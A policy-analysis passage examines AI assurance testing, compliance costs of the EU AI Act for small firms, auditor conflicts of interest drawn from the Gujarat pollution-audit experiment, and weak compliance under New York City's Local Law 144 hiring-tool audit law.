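A small firm should be able to find a company to do its testing, because the market is large. The UK's science and technology department estimated in 2024 that 524 companies in Britain sold AI assurance, its term for services that check whether AI is trustworthy, though only 84 specialised in it. In its plan for the market, published in September 2025, the department acknowledged that the quality of these services was unclear and that testers could not always get the information they needed. It proposed a code of ethics and a skills framework for the profession as first steps.

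The methods are also still developing. *AI Assessment in Practice* describes researchers building a certification scheme with a certification company, and TÜV AUSTRIA has published a white paper on its test catalogue. The faults it reports from customer projects include insufficient testing and a poor definition of where the system should work. A small firm can correct the poor definition before it pays anyone, by writing down which jobs, languages and kinds of applicant its tool is for.

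A small firm without a statistician will find it hard to tell a good test from a bad one. It can at least ask for a sample report, the number of cases behind each result, and the name of whoever will judge the answers. It should also agree with the tester beforehand on who will own the test cases and programs. If the tester keeps them, the firm may have to buy the whole test again after it next updates its system.

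### When the tested firm pays

A tester that depends on its customer for fees and future work has a reason to be lenient. It may also have helped to prepare the system. APA-OTS's *Vertrauenswürdige KI* (2026) presents TRUSTIFAI's gap analysis, technical inspection and certification by TÜV Austria as one continuous path. TÜV Austria offers to support customers from before a project starts and to prepare them for certification under its own scheme. Using one supplier for everything is convenient for a firm of twelve, but the certifier may then be judging a system that its own group helped to shape. Separate staff can reduce this problem, though TÜV Austria is a part-owner of TRUSTIFAI.

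The best evidence of how much such conflicts matter comes from pollution control. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996 the state had required certain polluting plants to hire a private auditor every year. The auditor visited three times, measured the pollution, and sent a report to the plant and the regulator.

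The rules were strict. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years and could strike off an auditor for false reports, and no audit firm could serve the same plant for more than three years in a row. But plants reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees per audit (roughly $480 at the time), while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000. At those prices, many auditors could not have been taking all the measurements.

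The experiment covered 473 small and medium-sized plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly chose 233 of them for a new system and left 240 under the old one. The new system made four changes:

- the researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to accept it;
- a central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, whatever the result;
- engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings on unannounced visits, usually within a couple of weeks;
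- in the second year the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Late in the second year, the colleges also made unannounced checks at plants under the old system, which let the researchers compare how honest the auditors were in the two groups.

| Result | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' readings of airborne particles just below the legal limit (75% to 100% of it) | 73% | 39% |
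| Repeat readings in the same range | 19% | 14% |
| Readings of all pollutants that auditors wrongly reported as within the limit | 29% | about 5% |

Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles, but 59% exceeded it in the repeat readings. The new system reduced false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more violations at the plants under the new one, so better auditors do not explain the change.

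Plants under the new system also polluted less than the others, by 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits (a standard deviation measures how widely the readings vary). The reduction was mostly in water pollution and came from the dirtiest plants. The difference was partly due to a few extremely high readings in the comparison group, and it shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 when Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme readings. The share of readings within the legal limits rose only from 57% to 60%, which could be chance.

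The regulator's penalties probably explain this pattern. Plants that exceeded a limit by less than half seldom faced closure or the loss of their electricity. When plants were at more than ten times the limit, the regulator ordered or threatened one of these penalties in over 70% of cases. The worst polluters therefore had much more to fear from an honest audit than other plants did.

The experiment tested all four changes together, so it cannot show how much each contributed. There is weaker evidence that paying auditors for accuracy helped, because the pollution they reported rose sharply when the bonuses began. The experiment also lasted only two years, and the colleges' engineers might have started colluding with the auditors over a longer period.

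### What carries over to AI

A firm that buys a test to find faults before launch has no reason to want a flattering result. It does have a reason when it wants a certificate to show customers, or a report that makes its file look complete. Small firms often want to use one test for both purposes.

An AI tester also has more room to be lenient than someone measuring pollution, because the AI tester chooses the cases as well as measuring the result. Even if every tester is honest, a firm that hires enough of them can get a passing result by luck. Suppose a CV tool wrongly rejects 12% of qualified candidates and the firm has set a limit of 10%. A test on 200 qualified candidates has a 23% chance of showing a rate within the limit. If the firm buys three such tests from different companies, there is a 54% chance that at least one will. With 864 candidates per test, the number calculated earlier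 for a margin of 2 percentage points, these chances fall to about 3% and 10%.

Annex IV requires all the test reports, so a firm that files only the best one breaks the rules. But under internal control, an outsider would learn of the others only if an authority investigated or someone at the firm disclosed them. A larger test therefore protects against selective reporting as well as chance.

The audit prices in Gujarat suggest that a buyer should also check whether a tester's price could cover the work. Suppose a tester offers to collect and judge 4,500 applications and compare two groups for €8,000. At the rates assumed earlier, the recruiters' work alone would cost €30,000. The tester must be planning to skip most of that work or give it to an AI judge, and the buyer should ask which.

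### Better and cheaper tests

Accreditation is the remedy sellers and governments propose most readily. In Singapore, participants in the pilot asked for an accreditation scheme, and the government announced one on 18 May 2026, according to EDB's *New Singapore scheme to certify firms that test and jailbreak AI systems* (2026). The scheme was due to open by the third quarter of that year. AI Verify Foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation* describes accreditation as free for testing firms and valid for 12 months at a time. The Edge Singapore reports that testers will have to prove their technical competence, financial stability and readiness to do the work.

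This would help a small buyer, who could choose from a list of competent testers without judging their methods. But the auditors in Gujarat were all certified, and they reported falsely until someone changed who chose them, paid them and checked their work. Accreditation also depends on a working accreditation body. TÜV-Verband's *Akkreditierungs-Readiness als Voraussetzung für einen funktionierenden EU-Binnenmarkt* warns that access to accreditation for new EU laws is faster and more reliable in some member states than in others. The association has an interest in this because its members need accreditation for their business, but slow accreditation would also leave small firms with fewer testers to choose from.

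Firms could also pool their testing through a trade association. If ten firms sell tools that rank applicants for warehouse jobs, recruiters need to judge the 4,500 applications only once, because whether a candidate is qualified does not depend on the tool. Each firm then pays €3,000 instead of €30,000. The association should keep the applications secret and run the tools itself, since a firm that knew the applications could adjust its product to them. It would also need the applicants' permission and would have to replace some of the applications regularly. Pooling works only for firms whose products serve similar jobs and languages.

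An association could also copy much of the Gujarat design by collecting a fixed fee from every member, assigning testers by lot and paying a second tester to repeat one test in five. No single firm could then reward a lenient tester with more work. The members might still press the association to choose easy criteria, so someone outside the industry would have to approve the criteria.

More firms would be able to afford testing if governments paid part of the price through vouchers. An Austrian grant programme, for example, supported Global Hydro's project, though it is unclear from the announcement whether the grant paid for the inspection. With an ordinary voucher, the firm still chooses its tester, so the conflict of interest remains. A government could avoid this by assigning each firm a tester and making the voucher valid only with that tester.

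Finally, many customers can rely on one test. TÜV SÜD (2024) set up a company in Singapore, AI Procured, to check AI products for the businesses that buy them. If a CV firm with fifty customers pays €30,000 for a test and passes on the cost, each customer pays €600, far less than its own test would cost. But the result applies only to the version and settings tested. If a hotel has changed the scoring weights, or receives the March report after an October update, it would need the firm to run the test again.

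## What does compliance cost, and does it weigh more on small firms?

Published estimates of what one firm would pay to comply with the AI Act range from about €6,000 to €600,000, mainly because they include different things. Some cover a single system and others a whole firm, and some assume that the firm has no quality management system. The most quoted figures come from one forecast, completed in April 2021, three years before the Act was adopted. Nobody can measure the actual cost until the duties begin.

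### The forecast of 17%

Renda, Arroyo and colleagues (2021) made the forecast for the European Commission in *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*. The team came from CEPS, a Brussels think tank, and the consultancies ICF and Wavestone. They considered a hypothetical AI system that costs €170,000 to develop and listed the tasks that five planned requirements would create. They estimated the minutes each task would take, priced that time at €32 an hour, and added the cost of purchases and extra staff.

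| Requirement | Yearly cost for one system |
|---|---|
| Training data | €2,763 |
| Documents and records | €4,390 |
| Information for users | €3,627 |
| Human oversight | €7,764 |
| Robustness and accuracy | €10,733 |
| Total | €29,277 |

The total is 17% of €170,000, which is the source of the "17% overhead" in many later articles. This figure assumes that the firm did none of this work before. Renda and colleagues expected existing good practice to reduce the cost to about €18,600, or 11%, by 2025. That reduction assumes that the best-prepared industry would save half.

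The 17% figure doesn't show whether compliance costs weigh more on small firms, because the method used to calculate it gives every firm the same percentage. A system that costs twice as much to develop as a standard one is counted as two standard systems, with twice the compliance cost.

The forecast appears to underestimate the cost of testing. Its figure for robustness and accuracy covers 79 hours of work (only 20 of them on accuracy), €5,000 for outside security tests and €3,200 for part of a data scientist's time. It allows €500 for buying data across all five requirements. Comparing two groups of applicants in the CV-screening example above would take 750 hours of recruiters' time and cost €30,000, which is more than the forecast's total.

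Most of the experts the team consulted also thought €32 an hour was too low. At twice that wage, the total would be about €53,000. The estimate excludes legal advice, at €250 to €1,600 an hour, and the income a firm loses while it waits to launch. But AI can now do much of the programming and drafting that the team counted as staff time in 2021.

The Commission used a much lower figure to support its proposal that year. It put the cost to a provider at about €10,000 per system, falling to between €6,000 and €7,000 by 2025. It treated human oversight as a cost for the user, and left out robustness and accuracy on the grounds that a competent firm would test its product anyway. This makes sense for a firm that already tests, but the estimate omits a cost that a firm without testing capacity has to pay.

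### The cost of a quality management system

The larger estimates concern the firm's organisation. Renda and colleagues put the cost of setting up a quality management system and taking one product through an outside assessment at €193,000 to €330,000, plus €71,400 a year. For a firm that only has to upgrade an existing system, they estimated €117,750 to €174,800. (The two column headings in the study's table are swapped, so a reader who skips the text will get this the wrong way round.)

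These numbers have a narrow basis, although people now apply them to every kind of AI firm. They come largely from Koen Cobbaert, an expert on health software at the electronics company Philips, who described a company with 100 employees launching one medical device. The researchers then showed the estimates to a workshop, where six of eleven respondents considered them the most realistic.

To cover smaller firms, the researchers assumed that, for most set-up costs, half is fixed and half grows with the number of staff. They treated yearly costs as entirely fixed. The table shows the first-year cost for a firm with no quality management system. The row for 12 employees, the size of the CV firm, is calculated with their formula.

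| Employees | First-year cost | Cost per employee |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | €179,000 to €256,000 | €14,900 to €21,300 |
| 50 | €216,000 to €319,000 | €4,300 to €6,400 |
| 100 | €264,000 to €401,000 | €2,600 to €4,000 |

The researchers calculate that compliance costs more than five times as much per employee in the smallest firm as in the largest. This ratio follows from their assumption about which costs are fixed, not from observations of real companies.

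The CV firm should pay less than the amounts in the table, because it uses internal control and needs no notified body. Without the outside audits and reviews, the same formula gives €132,000 to €188,000. This still includes €62,400 for a full-time employee to maintain the system, and few twelve-person firms would hire one for a single product. If an existing employee spends one day a week on it, the first year costs €82,000 to €138,000, excluding any tests. That is 5% to 9% of the €1.5 million turnover assumed earlier.

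### How €400,000 became the price for a small firm

In *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years*, a press release from the think tank Center for Data Innovation, Mueller said that a typical SME that "deploys" a high-risk system would face costs of up to €400,000. "Deploys" is misleading because the figure includes the cost of a quality management system, which only providers need.

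*Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021), from CEPS, the think tank behind the original forecast, objected that Mueller had probably added €330,000 and €71,400, and that a firm pays the full amount only if it starts without a quality management system. But Renda and colleagues had added the same figures in the original study, and gave €401,450 as the upper estimate for a firm with 100 employees. Mueller's number therefore matches the study, but calling it the cost for a typical small or medium-sized firm is inaccurate, because it is the highest first-year estimate for a company well into the medium class.

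CEPS was right about the €31 billion, the press release's other headline figure. Renda and colleagues' highest yearly forecasts for 2021 to 2025 add up to that amount if every AI system has to comply, but they expected only about 10% of systems to be high-risk.

According to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021), Commission staff argued that including the cost of a quality management system would be "misleading", because most companies that make AI already have one. Renda and colleagues considered SMEs less likely to have one, so the argument is weaker for small firms, even if it holds for most AI companies.

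The figures have since lost most of their conditions:

- Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Policy*, repeat both the €400,000 and the 17% as estimates for the Act as adopted.
- ACT, the trade association that campaigned for changes to the Act, wrote in 2026 that Commission impact assessments put the cost of one high-risk product in the hundreds of thousands of euros.
- The Parliament Magazine's *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators*, an article calling for postponement, gives €320,000 to €600,000 at the start for a firm of 50, and then up to €150,000 a year.

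The lowest figure in that last range is almost the same as the 2021 study's highest figure for a firm of 50, €319,000. If it came from there, the article has treated a maximum as a minimum and counted the first year's running costs twice, since the €319,000 already includes them.

### Two newer figures

*EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027* (Mills, 2026) attributes to the Commission an estimate that compliance costs €23,850 to €40,400 per system. Mills names no Commission document and gives no breakdown, so a small firm would need to find out whether the range includes tests, staff time or a notified body's fee before using it in a budget. The estimate also applies only to systems already subject to product-safety and quality-management rules. That might include the X-ray software but not the CV firm's system, and Mills expects firms without such systems to pay more.

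The second figure is the Commission's initial estimate that its November 2025 proposal for the 2026 amendment would save businesses, public administrations and the public a total of €297.2 million to €433.2 million. Because the total covers all three groups, dividing it by the number of small firms would not give the saving per firm. The proposal would have freed firms from the duty to support AI literacy and from registering systems they consider exempt from the high-risk class. The legislature kept lighter versions of both duties in the final text, so part of the projected saving has probably disappeared.

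People sometimes confuse this with the much larger €5 billion in the European Commission's *Simpler digital rules to help EU businesses grow* (2025), which is the possible saving by 2029 from a whole package of digital laws. The Jacques Delors Centre, a think tank in Berlin, calls the package's savings estimates "overly simplistic and one-sided" and warns that other effects could outweigh the savings. For example, a change could save firms paperwork but leave them less certain what the law requires.

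None of the projected saving makes a test cheaper, because the amendment kept the testing requirements.

### Why a fixed cost weighs more on a small firm

The effect of size depends on the kind of cost. The examples below come from the 2021 study.

| What the cost depends on | Example | When the firm pays |
|---|---|---|
| The firm | Setting up a quality management system: €80,000 to €160,000 for 100 employees | Once |
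| The number of systems | Technical documentation: €10,000 to €30,000 | Once per system, and partly again after a substantial modification |
| Time | An employee who maintains the quality management system: €62,400 | Every year |
| Use | Human oversight: €7,764 for an average system | Every year, and more if the system makes more decisions |

A firm with a turnover of €2 million would spend 3.1% of it on the €62,400 employee, while a firm with a turnover of €200 million would spend 0.03%. If the smaller firm makes a profit of 10% of turnover, the salary would take almost a third of that profit.

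In practice, the gap would be narrower. The large firm probably sells several high-risk systems and needs more people to look after them, while the small firm can manage with less than one full-time employee. Suppose the large firm assigns five people to this work and the small firm assigns one employee for one day a week. That is 0.16% and 0.6% of their workforces, so the small firm's burden is about four times as heavy, rather than a hundred times.

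An existing quality management system also lowers the cost. For the X-ray firm, which has 30 employees and a certified system, the 2021 formula gives €148,000 to €185,000. But this includes €62,400 for the employee, and Renda and colleagues acknowledge that a firm with a working system already does that employee's work. Without the €62,400, the range is €85,000 to €122,000. Much of the remainder is for outside audits, which the firm's notified body can partly combine with those for the device. The notified body may charge more per hour than the study assumed, though. BSI (2025), a British certification company, lists €545 for each additional hour spent changing a certificate, compared with the study's €300 to €400 for audits and reviews.

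Firms can also share costs. Participants in the 2021 study's workshop suggested common platforms where SMEs could split the cost of a quality management system. Firms could likewise pool test data, as described earlier. A firm that buys a well-documented component shares the supplier's costs with all the supplier's other customers.

These savings matter most to firms with many sales, because sales of the regulated product ultimately pay for compliance. A company with a turnover of €200 million that sells a niche system to ten hospitals may not earn back the system's costs either. But it can use income from other products to cover the loss while sales grow, which a firm with only one product cannot do.

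### What small firms report

In September and October 2025 the Commission consulted small firms about its digital package through the Enterprise Europe Network, an EU support network for SMEs, and received 106 written responses. The Commission's proposal does not give the number of firms invited, so the response rate is unknown, and firms annoyed by the rules may have been more likely to answer. The proposal reports broad support for lowering compliance costs, but only for all the consultations combined. It also calls the burden on small firms disproportionate without giving a figure.

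According to the European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025), which accompanied the proposal, many of those consulted wanted clearer rules more than different ones. Unclear rules cost a small firm money when it has to pay a lawyer to find out which tests it needs, or runs a test that later proves unnecessary.

In position papers for an earlier consultation, in 2020, at least 14% of SMEs and 13% of large companies raised compliance costs. By this rough comparison, small firms were hardly more likely to mention them, but the figures do not show how much the costs would hurt small firms.

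The associations that campaign for small firms provide little data of their own. ACT relies on the old estimates and on its members' concerns. Toffaletti argues that large providers can cope better than SMEs, but cites no cost figure or survey. The argument is plausible for the reasons above, but the associations' statements add no independent evidence for it.

### What happened under the GDPR

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since May 2018, so there is evidence of what firms spent to comply. Renda and colleagues collected several surveys, whose results differ widely. In a 2018 survey in Dublin, nine in ten SMEs had spent €5,000, while more than four in ten larger firms had spent over €20,000. In a 2020 report by the privacy software company DataGrail, 74% of SMEs had spent more than $100,000, and 34% of large enterprises had spent more than €1 million.

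In both surveys, larger firms spent more in total but probably less per employee. For example, a firm of 25 that spent €5,000 would pay €200 per employee, while a firm of 500 that spent €20,000 would pay €40. But the typical amount for an SME differs about twentyfold between the two surveys, and DataGrail sells products that help firms comply. Surveys may give only a vague idea of what a law costs, even after it takes effect.

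A 2017 consultancy forecast, also in Renda and colleagues' list, put GDPR costs at £300 to £450 per employee. It came out before the law applied, and the later surveys fit it poorly. If costs did rise in proportion to staff, small firms would be at no disadvantage.

Company accounts provide stronger evidence. In their 2022 paper *Privacy Regulation and Firm Performance*, Chen, Frey and Presidente compared firms with more and less exposure to EU markets, before and after the GDPR took effect. Profits fell by 8% and sales by 2% among the more exposed firms. Profits at small technology companies fell by almost twice the average, while large technology companies were relatively unaffected.

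*Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Demirer et al., 2024) used seven years of records from a large cloud-computing provider. After the GDPR, EU firms stored 26% less data and did 15% less processing than comparable US firms, as if data had become 20% more expensive. Because these figures are averages, they show that the law was costly but not whether it cost small firms more.

The GDPR results support the view that small technology firms suffer more, but the 8% figure can't be used to estimate what the AI Act will cost them. The GDPR affects almost every business with personal data, while the AI Act's high-risk rules apply to far fewer products. The GDPR can also reduce a firm's profits through the loss of useful data as well as through compliance costs. The survey of medical device makers described earlier suggests instead that large firms suffer more. Fewer makers chose the EU for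 their first launch, and the fall was larger among large makers than among small and medium-sized ones.

### Small providers

Compliance is very likely a heavier burden for small providers relative to turnover, because some of the work is the same whatever the size of the firm, and small firms more often start without a quality management system or a lawyer. The size of the difference is uncertain. Changing one reasonable assumption about an employee's time to another reduced the ratio between the two firms above from 100 to 4.

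Renda and colleagues expected the difference between small and large firms to become very small in the long term as competition pushed costs down, but they gave no data for this. Competition could well lower the price of advice, software and outside tests. It will not reduce the number of applications that a fair comparison requires, so testing costs may fall more slowly than paperwork costs. The Commission plans to evaluate the Act in 2029, which should allow it to replace these forecasts with data on what firms have paid.

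For now, a small provider can make a better estimate than any published one by starting with the tests its product needs, adding the hours for documentation and quality management, and getting quotes for the rest. Judging applications would be one of the CV firm's largest costs, and the 2021 study hardly counted it. A firm whose customers already hold reliable test data would get a very different estimate.

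### Small deployers

The estimates do not support the view that firms using AI pay the most, though some of the wording in the debate, such as Mueller's "deploys", suggests it. A deployer's main estimated cost is human oversight, which the Commission put at €5,000 to €8,000 a year, or about a tenth of one employee's time. The hotel with 40 employees would pay a small fraction of what the CV firm pays, and if it hires only thirty people a year, its manager should need much less than a tenth of their time for oversight.

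The hotel will also pay indirectly if the provider raises its prices. Excluding human oversight, the 2021 forecast of the compliance cost for one system is about €21,500 a year. A provider with fifty customers that passed on the whole amount would charge each of them €430. Deployers as a group could then bear most of the total cost, even though each would pay little.

Renda and colleagues made a similar assumption when they divided the total among industries. They allocated about 20% of the 2025 cost to manufacturing and only 6% to the IT industry, although IT firms develop much of the AI. They based these shares on each industry's size and use of AI, and assumed that developers would pass their costs on. Nobody had measured who pays, so the result is not evidence that users bear most of the burden.

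Small deployers face high compliance costs mainly when they become providers. The 15-person recruitment agency that built its own ranking tool bears a provider's costs alone, because the tool has no customers to share them. If it bought a finished product instead, it would pay only a share of the provider's costs.

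## Do costs push small firms toward weaker checks?

The claim is that compliance costs small firms more relative to their turnover, so they choose weaker checks and their systems are worse tested as a result. The EU's duties for high-risk AI systems don't begin until December 2027, so nobody can yet observe what firms do under them.

| Step | Evidence it needs | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Small firms face higher relative costs | What firms of different sizes spend on similar systems | Forecasts, and results from older laws |
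| Cost makes them choose weaker checks | How firms of different sizes test similar products under the same rule, and why | Comparisons with hiring tools in New York and with company audits |
| Weaker checks leave systems worse tested | Faults found by weak and strong checks of similar systems | One self-assessment, one pollution experiment, and statistics |

Small firms very likely face higher relative costs, though the size of the difference is uncertain. Weaker checks also likely miss more faults. In Autischer and colleagues' study, further tests of the emotion recognition tool exposed problems that its accuracy figure did not show. Small tests are also easier to pass by luck. The claim that cost makes small firms test less than large ones has the least evidence.

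The CV firm already has to use internal control, so it cannot choose a weaker procedure. It could run fewer tests within that procedure, or arrange its product so that the high-risk duties don't apply.

### Legal ways to do less

Article 6(3) lets a provider argue that a system with an Annex III use is not high-risk because it poses no significant risk. The system must perform a narrow procedural task, improve work that a person has already finished, detect patterns in past decisions without replacing human review, or prepare for an assessment. A system that profiles people is always high-risk. The CV firm's tool evaluates candidates from their personal data, which is profiling, so the firm can't use this exemption. A program that only converts CVs into a standard layout would probably qualify for it.

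Many products fall between the two. Suppose the firm sells a converter that also marks CVs that lack a qualification. The firm could call this preparation for the recruiter's assessment. But if recruiters never open the marked CVs, the program is in effect rejecting candidates.

The provider makes this judgement itself. It must write down its reasons, register the system in the EU database and show the reasons to an authority on request. The 2026 amendment, in the Future of Life Institute's copy, removed the summary of the provider's reasons and the list of countries where the system is available from the database entry. An outsider will still see which of the four grounds a firm relies on, but not its reasoning. An authority that disagrees can reclassify the system, and can fine a provider that misclassified it to avoid the duties.

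A firm can also narrow the system's stated purpose. This is often sensible, because a narrower tool needs fewer tests and applicants lose nothing if customers respect the limit. But Yew and colleagues point out that a customer that changes the intended purpose can become the provider, which gives the original provider a reason to be "unimaginative" about how customers will use a product. A large supplier could therefore pass the testing to a hotel or recruitment agency that is much less able to do it.

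A third option, under Article 111(2), is to sell the system before the duties begin and then avoid significant changes to its design. If the CV firm launched in November 2027, it would save at least €82,000 in the first year by the estimates above, not counting the cost of any tests.

It is hard to say which later changes would be significant. A recital in the original Act equates a significant change with a substantial modification, which is partly defined by what the provider foresaw in its first conformity assessment, and a system sold before the start date never had one. The firm may therefore hesitate to make any large change, even a useful one. If it finds in 2028 that the tool rejects too many older applicants, retraining the model could trigger all the duties the firm has avoided.

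Finally, the firm can leave the market, for example by selling only outside the EU or replacing the ranking with an ordinary keyword search. Applicants would then face no poorly tested AI from this firm, but their selection might not be fairer.

### Obeying the letter of the law

Yew and colleagues call conduct between legal avoidance and illegal evasion "avoision". They limit the term to conduct that complies with the letter of the Act, runs against its intent and benefits the firm. They sort it into three tiers, according to whether a firm tries to stay outside the Act's scope, use an exemption or get into a category with lighter duties. The table applies these tiers to hiring software.

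| Tier | What a firm might do | Would it work? |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Put a recruiter between the tool and the decision, and argue that the tool has no autonomy | Probably not, because the Act's definition of an AI system includes systems that make recommendations |
| Exemption | Call a trial with paying customers "research" | Probably not, because the exemption requires research to be the system's sole purpose |
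| Category | Sell the tool as a general assistant that can also read CVs | Not if the marketing promotes recruitment, according to the Commission's draft guidelines |
| Category | As a customer, rewrite the tool's instructions instead of retraining the model, to avoid becoming the provider | Perhaps, if the purpose stays the same and the provider foresaw such changes |

Another tactic they describe is "benchmark shopping", in which a firm calculates several measures of accuracy or fairness and reports the one that looks best. Their description concerns general-purpose models, but the tactic would also work under internal control. Article 9 requires the provider to define its measures and thresholds beforehand, but before the first sale nobody outside the firm has to check whether it did.

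These are mostly hypotheses. Yew and colleagues acknowledge that little such conduct had been documented under the Act, and they rely heavily on precedents from other laws. When the EU began to regulate genetically modified crops, for example, seed producers used radiation and chemicals to create similar plants that the rules did not cover.

The taxonomy doesn't show that small firms are the most likely to do this. Several of its examples involve large companies, such as Google, Microsoft and Volkswagen. A small firm may gain more from avoiding a fixed cost, but it needs legal advice to know which argument will work, which is another fixed cost. Yew and colleagues suggest that the EU consider requiring independent risk assessments. These would make it harder for providers to classify their own systems too leniently, but small firms would also have to pay for them.

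### New York City's audit law

New York City's Local Law 144 has required audits of AI hiring tools since 5 July 2023. *Null Compliance* (2024) describes it as the first law to require bias audits of commercial algorithmic systems. The law applies to any private employer in the city that uses a covered tool, so a hotel with 40 employees has the same duties as a bank.

According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), an employer that uses an AI hiring tool covered by Local Law 144 must hire an independent auditor every year, publish a summary of the results on its website and tell candidates that it uses the tool. The auditor calculates how often the tool selects people of each sex, race and ethnicity, then divides each group's rate by the highest group's rate. If a tool shortlists 50% of men and 38% of women, the "impact ratio"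 for women is 0.76. By a common rule of thumb in US discrimination law, a ratio below 0.8 calls for further investigation, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum.

This audit requires much less testing than the AI Act does. It doesn't measure whether the tool picks qualified people, or how the tool handles a bad scan or hidden text. A tool that shortlisted candidates by lottery would get ratios close to 1. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) call the required tests a minimum set in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*. While building software that automates compliance, they analysed published audits and found problems with the reliability of the data and the range of groups included.

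The law covers a tool only if it replaces or "substantially assists" human judgement. This means the employer relies on the tool's score alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule a human decision. If one hotel gives the score the most weight and another weighs the score and the interview equally, only the first needs an audit, even if both use the same software. Each employer decides for itself whether its use of the tool is covered.

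Fines range from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, so a single violation could cost up to $547,500 a year. The city has no central register of audits, and applicants can't sue under the law.

### What the absence of an audit shows

In October and November 2023, 155 students at Cornell University searched for the audits and notices of 391 employers, as a job applicant might. They spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, looking at its website and its LinkedIn and Indeed profiles. The researchers then checked the students' findings and emailed the employers.

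| Employers | Number checked | Audit reports | Notices to candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| With jobs open in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| With no jobs open there | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| All | 391 | 18 | 13 |

Only 11 employers had published both. This looks like widespread disobedience, but a missing report has at least seven possible explanations. The employer might:

- not use such a tool;
- not know about the law;
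- consider its tool outside the law;
- still be looking for an auditor;
- have an audit but keep it private;
- send its notices by email or post;
- have put the documents where the students did not find them.

The study calls this "null compliance", meaning that an outsider can't tell a violation from a case the law does not cover. Of the 267 employers with open jobs, 14 had published an audit. Those 14 could be all the employers that used a covered tool, or only about one in ten of them if half of the 267 used one.

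Of the 26 employers that replied to the emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Two of the other three supplied an audit, and the third said it used such tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York City.

Only nine of the 386 published impact ratios were below 0.8, which is suspiciously few. Auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market, and perhaps most, fell below that level. Several auditors also had clients that paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to publish it. One employer had removed its report before the students began, and an archived copy shows ratios below 0.8 for two groups. An employer that publishes a poor ratio gives evidence to anyone who wants to sue it for discrimination, so its lawyers may consider a fine under Local Law 144 the smaller risk.

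The audits also left out 20% of the ratios, as the city's rules allow, because each of the groups involved made up less than 2% of the data. Most of the missing ratios were for Indigenous groups. As with the CV tool's test plan, the smallest groups are the hardest to test for.

### The city's enforcement

A December 2025 audit by the New York State Comptroller called the city's enforcement of the law from July 2023 to June 2025 "ineffective", according to DLA Piper. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had waited for complaints, but many complaints could not reach it. Operators at the city's hotline misdirected 75% of the auditors' test calls about hiring tools.

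The department had also reviewed 32 published bias audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential problems. The department had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. The department agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, which include interviewing employers and asking for demonstrations of their tools where appropriate.

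Enforcement may now become stricter. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a client alert from November, describes a larger budget, more staff, a new research and analytics division and a commissioner, Sam Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. It advises companies to list their automated hiring tools. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) also orders a study of how such tools affect employees.

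In Illinois, by contrast, the amended Human Rights Act has prohibited the discriminatory use of AI in employment decisions since January 2026 and requires employers to give notice when they use AI in those decisions, according to Cunningham and Witt (2026). An employer there can't comply just by publishing an audit with a bad result.

### Firm size, discretion or weak enforcement?

The cost of an audit was probably not the main reason for the missing reports, because large employers would then have published far more of them than the students found. Only 5% of the employers with jobs open in the city had published a report, even though the sample probably contained mostly large and medium-sized employers. It came from companies that had recently hired at least two Cornell graduates, or one in communication or information science, as well as the country's top 100 internship providers and some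 employers that had already published audits. Few firms of 12 people would meet these criteria.

The replies suggest discretion rather than cost, because nearly all the employers that answered said the law did not cover them. But an employer whose real concern is money may prefer to give a legal reason. Sharing audits also reduces the cost. The 18 reports included only 13 different audits, because some employers that used the same software had posted the same one. The city's rules also let employers pool their data for an audit if each contributes its own, which should help a small employer with few applicants.

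Weak enforcement gave employers of every size a reason to skip the audit. If an audit cost $10,000, skipping it would save money unless the chance of a full year's maximum fine was above about 2%. The department had found one problem in 32 reviews, so employers had little reason to expect a risk even that high.

These results can't rule out an effect of firm size. The study's counts separate employers by whether they had jobs open in New York, not by how many people they employed. The sample was also too small for a comparison by size to show much. If 6% of large employers and 3% of small ones published audits, a study would need about 745 of each for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Even then, the difference might only reflect that large employers are more likely to use covered tools.

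Local Law 144 also regulates employers that use a tool, while the AI Act makes the provider responsible for most of the testing. An employer that skips its audit may know nothing about how its vendor tested the product.

Researchers will be able to see somewhat more in the EU, where a provider that relies on Article 6(3) has to register its system, so they can at least count the claimed exemptions. But a firm that never recognises that its product belongs in Annex III will not appear in the database, and firms that use internal control keep their test results in their own files.

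### Company audits and product defects

A US law on company accounts provides better evidence that firms change their behaviour to avoid an audit. Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires listed companies to report on their internal financial controls and have an outside auditor examine them. The regulator repeatedly postponed these requirements for companies whose publicly held shares were worth less than $75 million. Gao, Wu and Zimmerman (2009) found that some companies had reasons to stay below that limit. Compared with similar companies, those that stayed below it invested less, paid more cash to shareholders and released more bad news, all of which can hold down a company's market value.

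This suggests that the cost of a check can affect business decisions well beyond the check itself. But the companies were using an exemption based on size, and the AI Act has no such exemption from testing. A firm with 245 employees might delay hiring to keep its simplified quality management system, though it would still have to test its product just as thoroughly.

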